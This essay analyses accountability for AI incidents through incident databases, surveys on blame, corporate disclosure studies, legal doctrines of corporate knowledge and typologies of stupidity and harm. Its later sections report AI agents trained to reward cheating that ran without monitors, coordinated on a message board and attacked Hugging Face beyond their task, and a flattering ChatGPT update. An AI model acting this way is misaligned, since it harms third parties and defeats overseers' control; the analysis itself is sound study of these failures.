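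News reports usually describe the harm well but give little information about why it happened. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022), who both worked on the AI Incident Database, wrote that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. They labelled 41 incidents with the system's goal, its technology and the technical reasons for its failure, and marked each label "known" or "potential". About 51 per cent were only potential. The goals were nearly always obvious, so most of the potential labels must concern the technology and the causes. If every goal was known, about 61 per cent of the other labels were only potential.

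*RealHarm* avoids some of this uncertainty by including only incidents where all or much of the conversation with a chatbot is public. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68. They classed the harm to the deployer as mainly reputational in almost 90 per cent of the incidents. Flaws in the model caused 76 per cent of the failures, deliberate abuse by users 15 per cent and other technical faults 9 per cent.

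These categories do not record an organisation's decision to launch. If a manager chose to release a chatbot to customers without testing it and it invented a refund policy, RealHarm could still class the incident as a model flaw. The 76 per cent is therefore consistent both with widespread recklessness and with bad luck at careful companies.

RealHarm is more informative about how deployers responded to incidents. They made no operational change after 69 per cent of them, repaired the system after 19 per cent and shut it down after 12 per cent, or about eight incidents. Bad publicity alone therefore seems unlikely to make a company withdraw a chatbot. But many of these failures were minor, and a company can change a system without telling anyone.

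*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* makes a stronger claim about causes. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) attribute 83 per cent of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the traits workers wanted in a system and those it had. They also trace about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers, who tended to put speed and efficiency first. They reached these figures in four steps:

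1. A language model picked out 286 workplace incidents from the 1,256 in the AI Incident Database.
2. The researchers asked 202 workers and 197 developers what traits AI should have for particular tasks, such as being practical or imaginative. They could match 214 of the incidents to these tasks.
3. For each incident, they used a language model to judge whether the system had shown the opposite of the trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened anyway. They counted 179 incidents as caused by a mismatch.
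4. They held developers responsible if the surveyed developers had preferred the unwanted trait.

The 83 per cent figure refers to 179 of the 214 incidents that the researchers matched to a task. They could not match the other 72 workplace incidents, so the share of all 286 could be anywhere from 63 to 88 per cent.

The larger problem is the third step, because a language model had to judge from press reports whether an incident would have happened with a different system. It did this for 12 pairs of traits. If it wrongly blamed a trait from each pair one time in ten, independently, it would blame at least one trait in 72 per cent of incidents even if none was responsible. Some of the traits also come close to restating the error. For example, saying that a system that invents court cases is too imaginative doesn't explain why a law firm used it.

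The surveyed developers may not have built any of the systems in the incidents, so their preferences are only indirect evidence of what the actual developers decided. The study does support the more modest conclusion that people who build AI and people who work with it often want different things from it. An organisation could discover such differences before launch by asking its staff.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) started from published research instead of incidents. Their *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* lists ten causes of failure in how governments manage the security risks of AI. The broadest is "speed asymmetry", meaning that an employee can start using a new tool in minutes, while a government needs months or years to write rules for it. Another is a "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible for how front-line staff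 use AI. The researchers compared the list with five widely used sets of standards and found that none dealt with either problem in enough practical detail.

The governance vacuum describes Veterans Affairs well, since its health service had no formal way to track the risks of its chat tools. But Salahuddin and colleagues kept only causes specific to AI, which excludes savings targets and the fear of giving superiors bad news. Their list would therefore miss much of what went wrong with Robodebt. They present the list as a starting point and plan to test it with case studies and expert interviews.

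Older research on failed AI projects also points to management. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers, who most often attributed failure to people misunderstanding or miscommunicating what problem the AI was meant to solve. The interviewees may have been inclined to blame their managers, and the report covered projects that disappointed their owners, many of which harmed no one else. RAND also did the interviews before companies widely gave AI agents access to live systems.

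### Who answers for an error

An organisation is more likely to overlook a risk if nobody knows who is responsible for it. For *The Adaptive Advantage*, published in October 2026, the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, a quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*. Around 10 per cent chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

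These answers do not prove that managers within one company disagree, because a bank with a strong risk team and a ten-person design studio could each have a clear rule and still answer differently. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, offers better evidence of a gap. When he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report citing Bloomberg.

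Respondents to a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, answered differently. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports that 28 per cent would blame the board or executives for harm to the organisation, only 2 per cent would blame the vendor, and 20 per cent did not know. ISACA sells training and certificates in this field, so it has an interest in showing that companies are unprepared.

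Surveys by software vendors need even more caution. Workato, which sells a platform for controlling AI agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large American organisations in May 2026. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that six in ten agreed that their IT department had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Three-quarters expected IT leaders to take the blame if an agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer. More than a third said their organisation would try to settle a serious incident quietly. The last answer is the most believable because it reflects badly on the respondents' own employers, but it is a prediction, not a record of what companies did.

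IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of 1,035 decision-makers surveyed by G2, a software marketplace, had experienced an incident with AI agents. G2 counted hallucinations as incidents, so a made-up answer that an employee noticed and deleted could count the same as a data leak.

*Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (SUCCESS, 2026) describes an experiment, led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Some believed the documents came from an AI tool, some from a human colleague called Alex, and others from an AI team member called Alex-3. Across the 813 usable responses, the supposed source made little difference. But among managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee, those reviewing Alex-3's work checked it 16 per cent less intensively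 than those reviewing the tool's.

This is better evidence than a survey because the documents were identical and only the label differed. But the effect appeared in only part of the sample, and companies that give software a job title may differ from others in many ways. The finding fits what is known about automation complacency and suggests that a company can weaken a human check just by how it describes the machine.

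### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose important risks to investors in regulatory filings, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often these filings mention an AI incident that has already happened. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

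| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The four were Zillow's losses, two incidents at General Motors and one at Meta. A recheck moved another General Motors case into the first row, which makes little difference. Most of the general language was only loosely relevant, since 84 of the 278 filings covered both the technology and the type of harm involved. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosure they had missed.

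The result does not show that companies broke the law, because they only have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important. A chatbot's bad answer may cost Alphabet too little to matter to investors. Most disclosures followed large losses or legal proceedings, including a charge of about $304 million at Zillow and one of $478 million for Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation and other harmful content, or the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

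Allmendinger and colleagues found a similarly low reporting rate with a larger sample. Companies reported only 33 (1.7 per cent) of the 1,901 incidents for which the study had filings from before and after. The two studies share many incidents, so they are not fully independent.

They also compared each incident with the risks the company had warned about. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered 67 per cent of technical failures, such as false answers and security flaws. Coverage was lowest for harms spread across society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, at 2 per cent. For example, Alphabet's filings had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to Google Search cut traffic to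 independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in the disclosure of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when a company had already warned of the type of risk behind an incident, 88 per cent of these warnings stayed the same afterwards or changed only in ways unrelated to the risk.

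A general warning like this is weak evidence that a company was reckless. It shows that somebody at the company knew such harm was possible, but lawyers often add warnings to protect the company, whether or not engineers have found a fault. Filings also leave out much of the problem, because governments and private companies do not produce them. OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more incidents in the three databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

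### Missing incidents and missing successes

None of these sources records how many AI systems organisations have deployed, so their incident counts can't be converted into rates. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents at hospitals and 10 at shops. If 2,000 hospital systems and 200 shop systems were in use, the shops' rate of listed incidents was five times the hospitals' rate. If journalists also learned of half the hospital incidents but only a tenth of the shop incidents, the shops' true rate was 25 times as high. Waymo is an exception, because researchers can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven.

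Many incidents probably never become public under the name of the company responsible. An executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, told Bloomberg about an American retailer whose AI system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Entrepreneur's account of the incident does not name the retailer, so a researcher would not know whom to ask whether anybody had tested the system or warned against it.

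Failures also need to be compared with launches that went well. Failed checks contributed to 11 of the 13 cases in the table, or 85 per cent. If 85 per cent of harmless launches had the same weak checks, the table would give no reason to think the checks made a difference. If only 20 per cent did, weak checks would be strongly associated with harm. Measuring that share would require the internal records of companies that nobody has sued or investigated.

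Mandatory reporting would fill some of these gaps. Many risks appear only after deployment, so Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose reporting systems like those for medicine and transport. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. In the United States, the non-profit Future Society and others have called for a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Calculating an incident rate from such a database would still require a count of deployments.

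## Applying the typologies to organisations and to AI systems

Cipolla sorted people by what they and others gained or lost, while criminal lawyers sort them by what they intended or knew. An organisation is harder to sort because its members can gain or lose separately and may each know only part of a risk. An AI system is harder still because nobody has settled whether it can gain or know anything.

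### Gains and losses in four cases

This table classifies four organisations by the types in Cipolla's essay, first assuming each plan had worked and then using the results known by late 2026.

| Case | Who gained | Who lost | If the plan had worked | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Homeowners who sold at high prices | Zillow, its shareholders and its staff | Intelligent | Helpless |
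| Robodebt | Nobody for long | Benefit recipients and the government | Bandit | Stupid |
| Uber | Uber, which could run more test cars until the crash | Elaine Herzberg, and Uber, which stopped its road tests for months | Intelligent | Stupid |
| Grok | Possibly X, through more use | People whose pictures users sexualised | Bandit | Bandit, unless penalties exceed the gain |

An organisation's category can change over time. In 2017 the Australian government was collecting money from people who did not owe it, which made it a bandit. It became stupid once it had to refund the money and pay compensation. Zillow still looked intelligent in the summer of 2021, when sellers liked its offers and it had not yet resold most of the houses.

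The category can also depend on whether we judge expected or actual results. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by putting one operator in each test car instead of two, which adds a 2 per cent chance each year of a fatal crash. A crash would cost the company $50 million and other people the equivalent of $10 million. On average, the company gains $1 million a year and others lose $200,000, so the decision is banditry. In 98 years out of 100, the company gains and nobody is hurt. *The destructive effect of human stupidity* (Bárcenas, Kuperman and Kuperman, 2020) classes such a result as intelligent, because its version of the table requires only that others do not lose. In the other two years, the company loses $48 million and somebody dies, so the result is classed as stupid.

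Judging the decision by its expected result is fairer, but it requires an estimate of the risk, and a company that never measured the risk can choose an estimate that favours the launch.

The answer also depends on who counts as the actor. The ministers and officials who proposed Robodebt won approval for their budget saving, and taxpayers paid for its failure years later. For the ministers and officials, the early result was closer to banditry than stupidity. Some Zillow shareholders also avoided losses by selling in August 2021, at a price their buyers soon regretted.

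### Simulations of Cipolla's laws

Cipolla claimed that there are more stupid people than anyone expects. That is puzzling if natural selection works against people whose own actions leave them worse off. *Testing Carlo Cipolla's Laws of Human Stupidity with Agent-Based Modeling* (Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira, 2014) uses a simulation to find out when stupidity could survive such selection. Each of 1,000 agents started with 100 units of wealth and its own tendency to help or harm itself and others. In each round, one agent acted and another was affected. Agents died when their wealth fell below zero and split in two when it passed 200.

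The simulation covered 72 combinations of assumptions, each run for a million rounds. Stupid agents ended up in the majority in eight, only one of which began with a neutral mix of agents. Their success depended on the assumption that stupid agents suffer less than others from harm done to them. Sharing any overall gain or loss among the whole population also helped them. The simulation therefore supports Cipolla only under rather special conditions, though some organisations operate under similar ones. For example, a government department that wastes money does not go bankrupt, because taxpayers cover the loss.

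Bárcenas and colleagues treated stupidity as an occasional lapse that anyone can have. They placed 10,000 players on a network as intelligent, helpless or bandit types, and each player could copy its most successful neighbour. Each player also had a fixed probability of acting stupidly in any round. When that probability was low, intelligent players dominated. According to the formula they fitted to the results, intelligent players fell to half the population when the probability reached about 27 per cent in an orderly network, or about 43 per cent in a very disordered one. Above these levels, bandits took over and average wealth fell.

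The payoffs explain much of this. An intelligent neighbour adds 1 to a player's score and a stupid one subtracts 1, so frequent stupidity removes the benefit of having intelligent neighbours. Bandits gain more from their own actions, so others start to copy them. But the researchers chose these payoffs, and they themselves call Cipolla's essay "cartoonish". Neither simulation used data about real people, so both test whether his claims are consistent but not whether they are true.

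### Organisations that discourage questions

*The Stupidity Paradox* (Alvesson and Spicer, 2016) describes "functional stupidity", a habit of narrow thinking that an organisation treats as normal and that mostly brings good results, at least for a while. Staff do not question their assumptions, ask for reasons or consider the wider consequences of their work. Unlike Cipolla's stupid people, who lose by what they do, functionally stupid employees often win promotion.

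Questions take time, annoy colleagues and can threaten a manager's favourite project. Alvesson and Spicer draw on Robert Jackall's interviews at large American corporations, where managers had learned to tell the boss what he wanted to hear and to drop whatever he wanted dropped. One manager advised colleagues to "outrun your mistakes" by changing jobs before anything went wrong. In the example of the test cars, a manager who moves on after three years has a 94 per cent chance of leaving before a crash (0.98³).

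The book's main example is the 2008 banking crisis. Banks had bought bundles of debt that their senior managers did not understand. A few people pointed out flaws in the models used to value the debt, but their colleagues ignored them while the profits continued. At an IT consultancy that one of the authors studied, staff had to stay upbeat, so they avoided mentioning bad news.

The department that ran Robodebt had a similar fear of bad news. But Alvesson and Spicer's account does not fit the officials who removed the legal warning from a brief, because they understood the problem well enough to hide it. The account is also hard to test. It relies on interviews and observation, and its definition includes early success, so an observer can apply it to almost any failure afterwards. Staff in every organisation also leave many questions unasked because they have work to do. A fairer test is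 whether staff who raised a specific, documented doubt received an answer before anyone knew the outcome.

### When no single employee knows enough

When an organisation's staff ask few questions, fewer of them will know about a risk, which makes recklessness harder to prove. American prosecutors normally have to find one employee who had the state of mind the crime requires while acting within their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is then criminally liable for what that employee did. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a company in which one employee certifies to a government agency that there is no conflict of interest, while another knows of a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement even though neither employee lied.

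*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that a manager could exploit this rule by dividing the work so that no employee ever knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that avoids this problem. The trial judge had told the jury that if three employees each knew part of a reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine.

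One objection is that adding facts together does not supply the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose one cashier knows about a $5,500 transaction, another knows that the same customer made a second one, and a third knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* uses a similar example to show that the bank can hold all three facts without anyone working out that it must file a report. Recklessness raises the same difficulty because it requires awareness of a risk, not just possession of the facts that would reveal it.

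Courts have also mostly refused to infer a guilty intention by combining what several employees innocently knew. Nyquist and colleagues note that even the Bank of New England conviction seems to have rested on one head teller, who knew the rule and chose not to report a good customer. In a later case against the energy company PG&E, the judge told the trial jury that it could find the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In 2025 the US Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on individuals' misconduct.

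A company is most exposed to criminal liability when the law gives it a specific duty and it ignores breaches that its staff collectively know about. A court found a haulage company guilty on roughly that basis in 1974. Few such duties applied to the AI deployments described here. Arizona, for example, had hardly any rules that Uber's managers could have broken.

*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) proposes a sliding test. A court would ask how hard it would have been for the company to bring the information together, and whether similar companies would have drawn the right conclusion from it. At OpenAI, colleagues who had seen the test agents' message board could have told the leaders handling the 5 July incident about it in a short message, and that ease counts towards knowledge on this test. It is less clear that another laboratory would have understood what the board meant.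 The test's weakness is that a company could "know" something merely because it should have worked it out, which brings knowledge close to negligence.

In his earlier article *Corporate Criminal Minds*, Diamantis suggested letting jurors judge a company's state of mind as a whole, as people do in ordinary conversation. Jurors would then not have to identify one guilty employee, but if they know about a death, they may be too ready to decide that the company foresaw it.

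English courts traditionally found a company guilty only if a person who counted as its "directing mind and will" was guilty (Medcroft and Sagan, 2023). The Law Commission found in *Corporate criminal liability* that in practice the rule covers only a few directors and senior managers. In a case against Barclays, the courts held that even a managing director and a finance director acting together might not qualify if they lacked authority for what they did.

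BCL Solicitors, a London firm specialising in financial crime, defended the rule in a response to the Law Commission, arguing that criminal guilt is a moral judgement, so a company's guilt should depend on the people who control it. The Commission reports critics' objection that the rule makes small businesses easier to convict than large ones, whose directors are further from the wrongdoing. Parliament has since widened the rule, starting in 2023 with economic crimes by senior managers. But the change still requires one guilty manager, so it does not solve the problem of knowledge scattered across several people.

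Under both countries' rules, organisations can benefit from leaving risky decisions to junior staff, because the less leaders examine a tool, the harder it is to prove that they knew about its risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation, although managers never analysed whether the chatbot was suitable. Leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs similarly left much of the risk of their chat tools to individual clinicians.

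### Critch and Russell's six types

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort AI harms into six types by accountability. The type depends on whether a unified group created the technology, what that group expected and whether it meant to cause harm.

| Type | What the creators expected or intended | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | The 2010 "flash crash" |
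| Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society | A research prototype that escapes |
| Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk | A popular product that turns out to be harmful |
| Wilful indifference | They expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm | Pollution as a side effect of profit |
| Criminal weaponisation | They intended harm and were not acting for a state | Terrorism |
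| State weaponisation | They intended harm and were acting for a state | War |

This typology covers harm to a whole society, so most of the cases here are too small for it, but its distinctions are still useful. If OpenAI gained users from its flattering update and xAI gained them from Grok's image tool, Cipolla would class both companies as bandits. Critch and Russell's questions separate them. OpenAI's update fits "worse than expected", because the company did not expect the flattery to be so harmful. xAI had public warnings of the abuse, which points to "wilful indifference". Better tests might have been enough to prevent OpenAI's mistake, but xAI probably also needed a stronger reason to act on the warnings.

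Cipolla's table classifies identifiable actors, so it has no category for diffusion of responsibility. In the flash crash, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine a free algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some rejected people steal because they cannot find work, and police use the same predictions to decide whom to investigate. Each arrest then seems to confirm the algorithm's predictions. Employers may gain from every use while society loses, so punishing one employer would change little. Critch and Russell recommend rules that bind all users, just as food regulators limit lead even though the amount in one meal is too small to notice.

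Their questions leave out some things that matter for recklessness. They do not cover whether a risk was justified, so a developer who expects a substantial risk and takes every reasonable precaution still counts as wilfully indifferent. They focus on a technology's creators, but at PocketOS the founder's choice of token and the host's deletion rules both helped cause the loss. They also assume that a unified company has a single expectation, but knowledge within a company can be scattered, which is a problem for courts too.

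### Whether a learned system can gain, know or disregard

AI can cause harm without being hostile. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned systems, which pursue aims their designers did not want, from failures by the organisations using them, and note that the two can combine. The two combined in OpenAI's July tests, when models that training had rewarded for cheating ran without the usual monitors. The methods above can classify the organisation, but it is not obvious that they can classify the AI agents.

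To place an agent in Cipolla's table, we have to choose what counts as its gain. This could be the reward that shaped the model during training, its score on the current task or its developer's revenue. These can conflict. An update that made ChatGPT flatter users raised a training score based on their approval, but OpenAI had to withdraw the update. A test score also doesn't benefit the agent unless the developer uses it to train or select later models. Calling the score a gain is therefore a convenient way to describe the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent benefited.

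Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead after noting that the attack was outside their task. This looks like conscious disregard, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is conscious of anything. Knowledge is easier to define by what a system does. On this approach, an agent knows a limit if information about the limit reliably affects its actions.

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think courts can avoid this question. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew, so a company might escape liability by replacing a clerk with software. Ayres and Balkin would judge the software's conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design and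 use it responsible.

The best argument against this view is that lawyers already attribute knowledge to companies, although a company has no mind apart from those of its staff. If knowledge only requires that information guide conduct, an AI agent that records a limit and then plans a way round it has a better claim to knowledge than a company whose departments never shared information. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, similarly argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as actors and not just as tools. Groups of agents can behave in ways nobody programmed, such as colluding over prices. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from unlawful and criminal behaviour.

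Both sides can agree that an agent's owner would have to pay any fine, because the agent owns nothing. They differ most when an offence requires knowledge and no employee had it. If a court accepted that an agent can know something, it could attribute that knowledge to the company, much as it now attributes an employee's. Ayres and Balkin would examine the company's precautions instead. A court can check whether monitors were running but cannot be sure what an agent's notes mean, so their approach is easier to apply. It also makes blaming the software harder for a company. Campedelli's approach is more useful to researchers trying to predict what groups of agents will do.

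### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An engineer can ask whether an AI system fails in a consistent way without deciding whether it has intentions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model pursues the wrong aim every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers define incoherence as the total variance across a set of tasks divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones.

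Suppose three coding agents repeatedly attempt a job with ten automatic tests, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure.

| Agent's failures | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two tests every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Each test one time in five, at random | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Each test one time in 20, at random | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

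The top two agents fail equally often, but an engineer could predict only the first one's failures. The third is the most reliable and also the most incoherent, so a high incoherence figure does not mean that a model is worse.

The team, which included Anthropic researchers, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests consisted of multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repair tasks, and questions about how an AI should behave. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical function's lowest point.

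The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Comparing attempts at the same question also avoids the problem in the example, where greater reliability alone raises incoherence.

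Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy. In the step-by-step exercise, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right aim sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing bias. An agent cannot use averaging to correct an action that it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

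Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond the tasks they studied, nearly all of which had a known right answer. The researchers also believed that the tasks had no serious flaw in what they rewarded, and they warn that bias could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. Inconsistent results can also hide a consistent aim, as when a burglar tries a different window each night.

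Bias resembles Cipolla's bandit, whose aims make him predictable, and variance resembles his stupid person, who is unpredictable. But Cipolla's types depend on who gains, and an error can be consistent without benefiting anyone. Robodebt's averaging rule always gave the same answer for the same figures, so it had no variance, yet the government lost money on it.

### Bandits, fools and the Hugging Face agents

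The agents that broke into Hugging Face were stupid in Cipolla's sense if judged by their score, because they harmed another company without improving their results. But they were bandits if judged by the results they expected, because they were trying to cheat their way past a check on their answers, and no such check existed. Both classifications also apply to the company with one operator in each car.

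The agents' behaviour looks more like bias than variance, since most of those then active on the message board quickly joined in. But they were copying one another, so hundreds of agents are not hundreds of independent attempts. The July test was a single run, and to measure bias and variance, OpenAI would have to rerun the whole group many times with an empty message board and count how often it attacked an outside company.

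If there was a bias, it probably came from training that had rewarded cheating. Hägele and colleagues believed their tasks did not have this kind of flaw, so their forecast of accidental failures is a poor guide to this incident. Combining many answers, the remedy that worked for o4-mini, would not have helped either. It cancels random errors, but a majority of the agents on that board would have voted for the attack.
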